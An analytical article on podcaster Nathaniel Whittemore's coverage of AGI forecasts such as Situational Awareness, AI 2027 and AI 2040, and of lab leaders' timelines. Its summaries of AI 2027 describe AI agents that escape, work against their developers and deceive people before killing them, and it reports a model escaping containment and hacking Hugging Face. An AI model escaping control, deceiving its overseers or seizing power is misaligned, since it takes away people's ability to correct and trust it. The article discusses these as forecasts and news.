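# Nathaniel Whittemore on Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and AGI timelines

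## Whittemore, his podcast and his work on business adoption of AI

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW on air, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast of news and analysis about artificial intelligence. He also runs Superintelligent, a company that advises businesses on how to use the technology. Since his show began in 2023, some researchers and the heads of several large AI laboratories have said that machines able to do most human intellectual work could be only a few years away. Two such forecasts drew wide attention. Situational Awareness is an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. Whittemore takes such forecasts seriously, but he also spends much of his working day on the more ordinary problem of companies that buy AI tools and get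 little out of them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Speakers set different thresholds for AGI, so two people who give different dates may not be predicting the same thing. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Whittemore's company uses the word in its name but is not involved in building such a system. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which accelerates progress. People who expect this to start soon tend to have short timelines. Whittemore uses these terms fairly loosely. In The AI Daily Brief's *AGI Timelines Shift Forward* (2026), he talks about "code AGI" as a stepping stone to "full AGI", roughly meaning AI that can do a software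 engineer's whole job before it can do everyone else's.

### From crypto to a daily AI show

Whittemore came to AI from business and media, not computer science. According to AI Engineer's *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, a conference speaker's biography, he studied history at Northwestern University, graduated in 2006, and co-founded the university's Center for Global Engagement. He later edited a publication on social entrepreneurship for the petition site Change.org and was a principal at Learn Capital, which invests in education companies. He then hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on crypto and macroeconomics that the news outlet CoinDesk distributed. His author page there, CoinDesk's *Nathaniel Whittemore*, also describes him as a strategy and communications consultant to leading crypto companies, so before he moved to AI he was already covering an industry while earning money from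 it.

Whittemore began publishing his AI show on 4 April 2023 as The AI Breakdown. Nine days later, CoinDesk carried an episode of his crypto show titled "An AI Primer for Bitcoiners". For a while he covered both subjects, and he was producing two podcasts a day when the media company Every profiled him in *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024). He sold the crypto side, including its newsletter and YouTube channel, to Blockworks, a crypto media company, and kept the AI show.

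The podcast comes out six days a week, and a normal episode has two parts. Whittemore starts with a "headlines edition", which he promises will take around five minutes, and covers one main story after the advertisements. The 21-minute episode of 22 January 2026 is typical. The headlines covered advertising in Google's Gemini chatbot, Meta's chip plans, and two items about OpenAI. The main story was what the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He plays clips, reads out posts from X, and comments in between.

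Some episodes, often the Sunday ones, drop this pattern and focus on one essay or talk. On 1 June 2025, in a self-described "long-reads episode", Whittemore read and discussed Tim O'Reilly's "AI First Puts Humans First", and two weeks later he spent 16 minutes on an essay about the singularity by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He was still making such episodes on 1 November 2026, when he discussed "Cognitive Mercantilism", in which Venkatesh Rao uses the history of capitalism to think about abundant intelligence. Other episodes are practical sessions with a co-host, Nufar Gaspar, on topics such as testing a new model against your own tasks. In October 2026 Whittemore started a separate weekly podcast, How We Got Here, for stories with too much background to fit into the daily show.

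The publication Every called the show top-ranked on the technology charts in July 2024, when it had passed 300 episodes. By June 2025, a German podcast directory listed 684 episodes of *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*. The podcast database Rephonic shows about 3,000 ratings for *The AI Breakdown*, averaging 4.5 out of five stars, though people who rate a podcast mostly like it. The show seems popular in its niche, but it is hard to say how many people listen because none of these figures measures audience size.

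### What he sells

Whittemore told the consultant Erik Roth on McKinsey's podcast *The Committed Innovator* that Superintelligent had been through two or three versions. The first, from October 2023, was an education business. He thought companies were getting too little from AI mainly because employees did not know how to use the tools, so Superintelligent made short video tutorials. When it launched publicly in 2024, the company reported more than 1,500 paying subscribers and over 50 new tutorials a week. CDO Magazine reported that it had also raised $2 million from Learn Capital, Whittemore's former employer. Whittemore's own podcast advertised the tutorials, and the notes to one episode, *AI Is The Fastest Adopted Work Tech Ever*, offer half off the first month with the code "podcast".

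Tutorials solved only part of the problem. People who knew how to use a chatbot still did not know what to use it for, so the company added a way for teams to show each other what had worked. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, then made it practical to use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Whittemore concluded that executives would mostly want to know what agents could do for them.

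In response, he built the "agent readiness audit". Superintelligent's voice agents interview a client's employees about their work, and the software analyses the answers and recommends where to use agents first. The voice agents can talk to everyone, while human consultants usually have time for only a small sample of staff. The company then compares the opportunities it finds with its own database of use cases and writes a roadmap, according to AI Engineer's profile *Superintelligent*.

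At first, nearly all of Whittemore's clients asked where to begin. By the time he spoke to McKinsey, many of the organisations he saw were one or two years into an AI strategy and stuck, and he was calling the new version of the audit "plateau breaker". He told Roth that they get stuck because their data is in poor shape and because departments move at very different speeds with nobody coordinating them. Companies also often find that a process they want to automate isn't written down, and only the people who do it know how it works.

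His other commercial tie is to KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. In July 2025 he hosted *You Can With AI* (2025), a seven-part KPMG podcast about AI in large companies. KPMG's US firm holds the copyright. He co-hosted a second season, which KPMG says is about "practical execution". KPMG also advertises on The AI Daily Brief.

So Whittemore makes money when businesses adopt AI, and he is open about it. He told McKinsey that his two companies are independent but that the podcast is "the funnel" for Superintelligent and a way to build credibility.

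Selling AI readiness audits could bias Whittemore towards urgency, since a manager who thinks that AI is moving fast and that her company is behind is more likely to buy one than a manager who thinks AI is a fad. Less obviously, it could also bias him against the view that superintelligence will overturn the whole economy in two years, because someone convinced of that has little use for an audit either. The outlook that suits his business best is that AI is enormous, close, and manageable for firms that prepare, which is pretty much his outlook. This doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against evidence from people who don't sell audits.

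Whittemore's analysis is sometimes close to what he or his sponsors are selling. At the 2024 launch he said that AI might empower people or disrupt society on an unheard-of scale, and that the outcome depended largely on giving individuals "the learning resources they need", which his company was then selling. When McKinsey asked him what 2026 would bring, he put context and data first and said that systems separate the leaders in business AI from the laggards. The January 2026 episode of The AI Daily Brief carried an advertisement for his audits on nearly the same theme, that the big issue in enterprise AI that year would be the quality of the infrastructure underneath it. On 28 June 2025 he devoted an episode to a KPMG survey of just over 130 executives, which found that full deployments of AI agents had tripled in a quarter. KPMG, which sells AI consulting, was one of the show's sponsors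 that month.

On the other hand, Whittemore has turned down work that would probably have made him money. Clients need someone to map their existing processes, the audits lead straight into that work, and he reckons there are billions of dollars' worth of it. He told Roth he doesn't want it, because process mapping is based on the assumption that machines will copy the way humans work, and he expects them to find their own, better ways before long. He also said that plenty of other companies already offer it, so his decision wasn't based only on an expectation of fast progress. Still, someone who talked up AI's speed only to win customers would have had good reason to take the work.

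The business also gives him knowledge that a commentator who only reads the news lacks. He says he has interviewed thousands of executives and ordinary employees, and through the audits he sees where AI projects stall. This is good evidence about what slows companies down, but weaker evidence about how companies in general are doing, because his clients chose to pay for help. His survey of returns on AI investment in late 2025, which gathered 5,124 use cases from 1,245 people, has a similar limitation. The AI Daily Brief announced that 82 percent of organisations reported a positive return and 37 percent a significant or transformational impact. But the participants volunteered from an audience that already follows AI closely, and they graded their own projects. Whittemore calls the findings directional, which seems right.

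### His general outlook

Whittemore talks far more than he writes, so most of the evidence for his opinions is in recordings and automatic transcripts. The transcripts need some care because the software garbles names, omits quotation marks around the posts he reads aloud, and labels his commentary and the advertisements as the same speaker. For example, the transcript of the January 2026 episode includes a passage on the "harsh truth" that companies waste money on AI tools their staff barely use. The passage sounds just like him, but it is an advertisement for a firm that sells AI coaching.

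The shortest statement of his position is an episode of 13 June 2025, "Why Your Company Needs to Move Faster on AI". In the show notes Whittemore makes three claims:

1. AI is advancing more quickly than people realise.
2. It will also change more than people expect.
3. The companies that are winning ten years from now will have secured that position within the next one or two years.

The first two are claims about the technology, and many people who forecast AGI would agree with them. The third is a claim about business, and it doesn't follow from the others. If AI improves that quickly, a company could sensibly skip the clumsy early tools and buy something better and cheaper in two years. Early movers will stay ahead only if they build up something that latecomers can't buy. Whittemore's account of the plateau suggests this might be clean data and departments that work together, which take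 time to achieve whatever model a company uses. But he also expects some of today's process mapping to be obsolete soon, which weakens the case for starting early. Nobody can judge this prediction yet, because his window of one to two years closes in June 2027 at the latest and the decade it is supposed to decide runs to 2035. The sponsors of that episode included KPMG and the agent readiness audit.

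He spoke more personally in January 2026, after playing clips of the heads of the AI labs discussing whether they would slow down if everyone else did. He disagrees with many of the people most worried about AI about what will happen, including to jobs, but he said that "simple humility demands that we take this seriously". He argued that everyone in AI, from those who want to speed it up to those who fear it, shares the belief that the change will be immense, and he thinks unlikely coalitions could form around that belief to help society adapt. He was irritated by proposals like a six-month pause or a moratorium on data centres, which he sees as made for social media and politically hopeless. He said one of his greatest frustrations is "time wasted on dumb conversations when we desperately need good ones".

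Whittemore thinks the good conversations about AI are mostly about how people use it. When Apple researchers argued in June 2025 that language models only match patterns and don't truly reason, he answered, according to the show notes, that businesses care less about the semantics than about what the tools can do. He told McKinsey that companies leave too many employees to work out the tools alone, even though with most new technologies a tiny fraction of people discover the good uses and everyone else copies them. The show's topics fit this view. The AI Daily Brief put out fifty entries between 24 September and 19 November 2026. One title mentions recursive self-improvement and none mentions AGI, while many are about how companies and individuals use AI, what they spend on it, and which model suits which job.

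He also recognizes that his business depends on the laboratories having other priorities and leaving outside firms like his to help customers use existing AI. He told Roth that if the laboratories really are in a race to AGI or superintelligence, there is a very strong argument that it would be a waste for them to assign engineers to that work.

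## His coverage of Situational Awareness and AI 2027

### The sum behind Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner released Situational Awareness, a 165-page paper, on 4 June 2024. He thinks the AI labs are racing to build superintelligence and will probably succeed before the end of the decade. His case for the first stage, AGI by 2027, rests mostly on a fairly simple sum.

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the abstract for a talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he estimates that computing power for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add about another half. Each half is a factor of roughly 3.2, so together they give developers about ten times more from their training runs each year, or 10,000 times more over four years. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's models went from about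 the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If a similar increase produces a similar jump, the next one would come in 2027, four years after OpenAI released GPT-4. So he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The full essay gives a range of three to six orders of magnitude for those four years, with a best guess of about five. The simple sum falls inside that range but is a tenth of the best guess. The range is very wide for a four-year forecast, because at one order of magnitude a year its ends are three years of progress apart.

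He then adds "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer and work on a task for days. He doesn't convert the resulting gains into orders of magnitude, so they are in addition to the sum.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from inputs to abilities. The trends in computing power and algorithms are measurable, but "preschooler" and "high-schooler" are loose comparisons, and the calculation doesn't show that another 10,000-fold increase would produce an AI that can replace a human worker. Two months after the essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) similarly argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

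Superintelligence follows quickly if AGI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines laboratories running hundreds of millions of copies of their AGI, which could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is five orders of magnitude. The unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* therefore puts vastly superhuman AI about one year after AGI. This forecast depends on research speeding up roughly in line with the number of researchers, which might not happen if the AGI copies all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

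The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds the essays' dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected that models would use more computation on each answer and that power would become a bottleneck. He also expected the US government to tighten security around AI, but commercial deals and looser export controls have run counter to that forecast.

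There is little sign of what Whittemore thought of Situational Awareness, since none of the 20 episodes he published between 22 May and 18 June 2024 names it in the title. One episode covers the "right to warn" letter, which current and former AI lab employees published on the same day as Situational Awareness. The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led AI 2027, and Whittemore has said much more about AI 2027.

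### AI 2027 as Whittemore tells it

AI 2027 turns a similar argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* sets out the story's main stages. OpenBrain first builds a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then a superintelligent one, and each speeds up the work on the next. In early 2026 the company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent, and by September 2027 it makes a year's worth of progress every week.

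Whittemore went through the AI 2027 scenario in *AI Optimism vs. AI Pessimism*, an episode of The AI Daily Brief, on 14 July 2026. He called it "for lack of a better term, a doomsday scenario". In his summary, AI agents are hapless in mid-2025. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1, which is good at coding and at helping to train other models. China joins the race in 2026. Early in 2027 the US government notices how well Agent-2 can hack and considers nationalising the company, but China steals the model. After that, he said, "the scenario spirals off into AI doomer fanfiction". Agent-3 is more powerful and harder to align, AI replaces all work, and by the end of 2027 society is struggling to bring AI back under control.

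This is a recognisable summary, but he leaves out how the story ends. In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and a later AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds safer systems, and people survive under the control of the few who command the AI. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an interview about the sequel, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second ending is grim but not doomsday, and in it people notice the danger and act on it.

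He also makes the early chapters of AI 2027 sound cruder than they are. The mid-2025 agents are unreliable, but according to the Center for AI Safety's summary, they already show promise in specialised coding and research. For 2026, Whittemore mentions "the start of undeniable AI job loss". In the scenario, AI has by then both taken and created jobs, which is fairly close to Whittemore's own view that AI will add jobs on balance. AI also does not replace all work by the end of 2027. Most of the acceleration happens inside OpenBrain, and the rest of the economy takes years to catch up.

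Whittemore loses patience at a strange point. Agent-3 is the scenario's superhuman coder, which is close to the "code AGI" he had treated six months earlier as a stepping stone to full AGI. So what he calls fanfiction begins with something he considers a plausible next step. He could still reject what follows, since an AI that codes better than anyone may lack good judgement about which research to do, and its goals may not diverge from its makers' in the way AI 2027 describes. But he didn't make those specific objections in that episode.

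### The authors and their forecasts

Earlier in the same episode, Whittemore complained that the "AI experts" who sign petitions about AI risk are typically "Internet bloggers" who have made a career of turning science fiction into prophecy. He was talking about the signatories, not AI 2027's authors, although a listener could easily connect the two. The description would fit at most one of the five authors, Scott Alexander, a blogger who volunteered to rewrite the others' material in a more engaging style. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research and founded a policy organisation, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard.

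It doesn't fit the petitions very well either. In the same passage, Whittemore criticised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

The scenario also comes with published forecasts that other people can critique. AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, covers two of their main inputs, growth in effective compute (the quantity in Aschenbrenner's sum) and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, and the authors think each doubling may take less time than the last.

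That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time. All future doublings then take a total of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, at which point the curve goes to infinity. If every doubling took five months, it never would. A critic can reasonably say that choosing this shape for the curve assumed much of the conclusion. But it's still a model with stated inputs, and "fanfiction" is a poor description.

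Kokotajlo also has a track record from "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's launch post, Alexander says that Kokotajlo got it all right, then concedes "not literally all". A predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The US restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, well before the dates he had given. Alexander is a co-author praising a colleague, but the errors he lists don't show that Kokotajlo habitually predicts everything too soon.

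Events have moved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Alexander hedged on the first day, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In an interview that Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, and by that November his own estimate was around 2030. Early in 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the others were on track. At that pace, the events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. Later that year, the authors moved their dates earlier again.

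Some events came sooner than in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape, hack into other computers and survive there. Two weeks after the "fanfiction" episode, Whittemore reported a real case in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Nothing in Whittemore's report suggests that the model was trying to survive or copy itself, so the case differs from the scenario, but it is much closer to it than a listener to the earlier episode would have expected. The US government also intervened earlier. By July 2026 it had already made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 model, whereas in the scenario officials only start thinking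 about taking control of OpenBrain in February 2027.

The evidence on jobs in mid-2026 favoured Whittemore. He read out a post by Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, who said that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had effectively not changed since the AI boom began. Imas had asked technologists and economists who had predicted large job losses whether this surprised them, and most said yes. AI 2027 predicted that trouble in the job market would start with junior programmers in late 2026, so an overall unemployment rate from July is a weak test of that prediction, but it does count against predictions of mass unemployment by then.

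### AI 2040: Plan A

Whittemore came back to AI 2027 because its authors had just published a sequel, AI 2040: Plan A, which describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the world spends the decade before that solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. AI 2040 calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and introduces it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

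He liked this document better than AI 2027. He said it has many of the same problems, but because it is a plan, people can discuss what they would do if the worrying things happened. The newsletter version of the episode, The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs AI Pessimism* (2026), describes the document as "more like a roadmap than a warning".

His preference makes sense for someone who advises companies, since an executive can debate a plan without deciding when superintelligence will arrive. But Plan A's claims about the technology are no more modest than its predecessor's. In Whittemore's own summary, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Rodriguez and Cox add that even the slowdown would involve economic growth roughly doubling every year, which he didn't mention and which would startle most of his listeners. Anyone who thinks AI 2027 is wrong about the speed of progress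 has the same reason to reject Plan A, since it would ban an intelligence explosion they don't expect.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose post Whittemore read out, made roughly this objection. Lee found the plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies something near omnipotence and people like him who don't. This is probably the main disagreement, though AI 2027 assumes less than omnipotence. In its extinction ending, the AI takes until 2030 to get rid of people, and until then it persuades them to trust it and to build the robots and factories it needs. AI 2027 does assume that very good research ability would turn into power in the physical world within a few years. Lee could accept that an AI will have that ability and still doubt that it would lead to such power so quickly.

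Ramez Naam of Singularity University, a technology education company, argued that Plan A uses a fictional threat to justify surveillance and control that governments would certainly abuse, and that a scheme against concentrated power would strengthen the most powerful institutions on Earth. Plan A partly answers this by emphasizing reversibility and the spreading of power. But two rival governments can't verify such a ban without watching each other's computing closely, and neither is likely to give up that ability once it has it. Naam's criticism is strong even if the threat is real, but in that case the surveillance might be worth the risk of abuse. He can avoid that trade-off only by assuming the threat is fictional.

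Kokotajlo discussed other criticisms of the plan with Lawfare in August 2026, including some from the researcher Tom Davidson, and explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. He also defended "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a policy out as a concrete story to see where it breaks. Whittemore liked Plan A for a similar reason. The same reasoning supports writing scenarios like AI 2027, because the detail makes mistakes easier to find.

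### His case against open letters

In the July episode, Whittemore objected partly to the format of AI-risk petitions. He argued that most people distrust a closed-door meeting of experts, whatever the experts want. He also said that the arguments weren't connected to the actual state of AI. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but GPT-4 didn't look dangerous to casual observers. His criticism seems right as an explanation of why the letter failed to persuade people, but weaker as an objection to its content. The signatories were worried about later systems, and a warning issued only once the danger is visible may come too late.

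He contrasted these petitions with "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI and the economy that 16 Nobel laureates and about 200 economists and AI researchers had signed. He read it out in full, praised its use of "may" and "could", and liked that it asks for research and preparation without prescribing a policy. But the gap between the economists and the people who forecast superintelligence is smaller than Whittemore made it sound. "We Must Act Now" says in its first sentence that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and in its second that the change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who led the effort, had hosted Aschenbrenner for a public conversation about Situational Awareness in 2024.

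Two weeks later, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" met one of his main objections, because it came from people working at AI companies rather than from bloggers. More than 1,100 employees had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it.

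Whittemore still disliked it. He said open letters belong in the "junk heap of history", and made no exception for the economists' statement he had just praised. The signatories blamed "competitive pressure" for their inability to slow down. Whittemore took them to mean a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone achieves nothing, but he expected the public to hear that they didn't want to stop making money while others still were. He asked why Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman hadn't written a joint statement on when a slowdown would be necessary, or set a date for the next round of talks. He also found it naive to hand this power to a government that was then improvising its AI policy. These criticisms are good, and more useful than his jokes about doomers, because they suggest what the signatories could have done instead.

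Both episodes end hopefully. On 14 July he said that people now debated AI with more nuance, humility and interest in facts. On 29 July he argued that the letter, despite its faults, made the worst outcomes less likely. He had long objected that talk of AI risk assumes "we're just going to sleepwalk into disaster". He had always expected alarming events to wake people up along the way, and he thought several had happened in 2026. He compared this to Wall Street, where he believes that constant talk of an AI bubble makes a catastrophic one less likely.

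He is right that people have noticed, and that this is better than the alternative. But the comparison with Wall Street isn't very reassuring, because a nervous investor can sell without anyone else's agreement, but a laboratory that slows down by itself may just fall behind. Officials in AI 2027 also see the danger months in advance, and the committee that decides Agent-4's fate has read the evidence against it. In the ending where almost everyone dies, the committee keeps going because its members fear that China will overtake them.

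## His coverage of the dates that lab leaders give for AGI

AI lab leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they raise billions of dollars based on what those models might become. Their dates for AGI are therefore well informed but hard to take at face value. Whittemore has to decide how much to believe whenever one of them gives an interview.

### OpenAI in the winter of 2024–25

In December 2024 Sam Altman told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner, and matter much less, than most people think. Whittemore covered these "bold predictions" in *Altman Says AGI Coming Faster Than We Think*, along with ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

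Whittemore returned to the subject soon afterwards, probably in January 2025, in *Is AGI Coming Sooner Than We Think?* He discussed how OpenAI's leaders had reopened the argument about how near AGI, and even superintelligence, was. The best-known statement from those weeks is Altman's essay "Reflections", in which he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as the company had traditionally understood the term, and was beginning to aim beyond it.

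The notes to both episodes describe OpenAI's claims without endorsing or disputing them, so they show that Whittemore thought the subject mattered but not how much he trusted Altman. Altman hadn't committed to a year, which made his forecast hard to disprove.

### Five years or two

A year later, Whittemore had specific timelines to discuss. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that AGI was about five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated one to two years.

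Amodei and Hassabis disagreed mainly about what happens once AI can write software. Amodei expected AI to do a software engineer's whole job very soon, and thought this would start recursive self-improvement. Whittemore said on The AI Daily Brief that this was why Amodei's date was earlier, and that more and more people shared Amodei's view. Hassabis, he said, seemed to think the "last mile" was harder, and that more computing power and self-improving code wouldn't be enough to cover it.

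Whittemore suspected that even Amodei expected AGI sooner than he said. He said the two-year figure "almost feels like him hedging to not sound insane". A clip he played gives this some support, because in it Amodei says "one to two years", and two is the cautious end of that range. But Whittemore was going by Amodei's manner, and it is just as natural to suspect that Amodei expected AGI later than he said. Anthropic needed investors, and a company that expects AGI in a year or two is easier to fund than one that expects it in ten.

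The episode's title, "AGI Timelines Shift Forward", doesn't fit Amodei's forecast very well. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. His forecast at Davos of one to two years means 2027 or the start of 2028, so his date had not moved forward. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 had recently pushed his estimate back to around 2030. The bigger change was in how sure people sounded. Whittemore noticed this too, saying that the AGI talk at Davos had seemed highly theoretical a year before and that he now heard "a different confidence in the predictions".

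### Amodei's record on coding

Whittemore checked only one earlier prediction, which was about programming. He recalled that Amodei had said at the previous year's Davos that AI would take over much of software engineering within about a year, and that people were extremely sceptical. Whittemore allowed that one could quibble about the timing, but he thought Amodei had proved "more directionally correct than directionally wrong".

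Being directionally correct is a low bar. Anyone who said in early 2025 that AI would write a lot more code met it, including people who thought it would take a decade. Whether Amodei's record makes his AGI date more believable depends on how accurate his timing was.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports figures from his company, Anthropic, on how much of its code Claude wrote. The share was less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 80 percent by mid-2026. Even a company that makes some of the best coding tools in the world was therefore still short of the share Amodei had expected by September 2025. He was too optimistic about the timing, but he was much closer than the people who thought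 the idea was absurd.

At Davos he made a new prediction, that within 6 to 12 months AI models would do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, from start to finish. That window closes in January 2027, and by early December 2026 only the "most" part looked defensible. In October, The AI Daily Brief reported on Spawn, a company whose ten people used a fleet of AI agents to ship 77,000 code changes in a month, or over 250 per person per day, far more than anyone could have read carefully. But on 18 November the show also covered complaints from early testers that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 stopped halfway through coding projects, which falls short of doing an engineer's job from start to finish.

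AGI dates depend more on whether all this code speeds up research. Anthropic's code output per person reached eight times its earlier level in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one, and that AI help with coding explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. Amount of code is a poor measure of work, but the gap between eight times the code and roughly twice the progress suggests that writing software is no longer what mostly holds researchers back. They still have to decide which ideas are worth trying and wait for chips to run the experiments. This roughly fits Hassabis's view of the last mile, although a doubling is still a lot, and the next one could come faster.

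There are reasons to be careful with METR's figure. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The report also came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, in which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. METR itself said the estimate had "substantial uncertainty".

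### How the dates moved during 2026

Hassabis's estimate changed more than Amodei's. The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026) that he now expected AGI within two to three years, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In nine months his date had moved from about 2031 to 2028 or 2029. He and Amodei were three or four years apart at Davos and are now perhaps one or two.

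Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower standard that he calls "minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the mental work an ordinary person can. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that Legg's 65 percent was provisional, and that he was confident only that the chance was above half. Because the two men define AGI differently, both could turn out to be right.

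AI 2027 also moved back towards its original date. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), each of its forecasters now expects AI to beat top human experts at some point between September 2027 and September 2028. This confirmation is less independent than it looks, because they moved their dates mainly in response to METR's finding about Anthropic. If that estimate is too high, the new dates are probably too early.

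Some of Amodei's colleagues seem to expect slower progress than he does. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a more than 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Amodei expects AI that builds better AI to bring about AGI by early 2028 at the latest. Clark's estimate leaves up to a 40 percent chance that full self-improvement will not happen by the end of that year. Anthropic was similarly guarded in *When AI builds itself*, which describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

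In June, Whittemore devoted an episode of The AI Daily Brief, *What OpenAI and Anthropic Think Happens Next With AI*, to what the two companies had published about self-improvement. On 3 November he released another, *AI Lurches Toward Recursive Self-Improvement*. That same week, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had added to its stock market filing a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This is an unusual risk to list, though companies list all sorts of risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

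The November title is stronger than anything he said in January, but it isn't good evidence that he changed his mind. He already found the idea plausible at Davos, and the evidence for it had improved since, which could by itself explain the stronger title. "Lurches" also suggests that he sees the progress as uneven. When he went through "The 5 Debates Shaping AI" on 11 October, he included questions like whether AI revenue can justify the spending on infrastructure and who should regulate the technology, but not when AGI will arrive.

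### His argument against a pause

An interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they would support a pause if they knew every other company and country would join. "I think so," Hassabis said. He had long imagined that as AGI came close, the best scientists would work on it together in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory. But he thought it would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and wished he could slow down to match it. He said he couldn't because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

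Whittemore was impatient with the whole topic. He expects less disruption to jobs than many campaigners do, partly because he thinks they underestimate how much humans want to deal with other humans. Out of humility, he still wanted society to prepare, but he argued that a pause isn't a realistic way to do it. The US Commerce Secretary had told the forum that same week that globalization had failed, and Whittemore saw neither the political capital nor the will for an enforceable international pause. He concluded that people campaigning for a six-month pause or a moratorium on new data centres are using up energy that could go into coalitions to help society adapt.

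The last step in Whittemore's argument is the weakest. He assumes that campaigners would otherwise work on adaptation, but someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has little reason to switch to retraining schemes. Large demands can also make moderate ones easier to accept.

The campaigners heard Hassabis's answer differently. Michaël Trazzi, who had joined a hunger strike against the AI race four months earlier, wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did, but that it wasn't enough for one company to say so. This reply is better than Whittemore acknowledged. If every lab would pause as long as the others did, the problem is coordination, and getting each lab to say so publicly is a sensible way to start.

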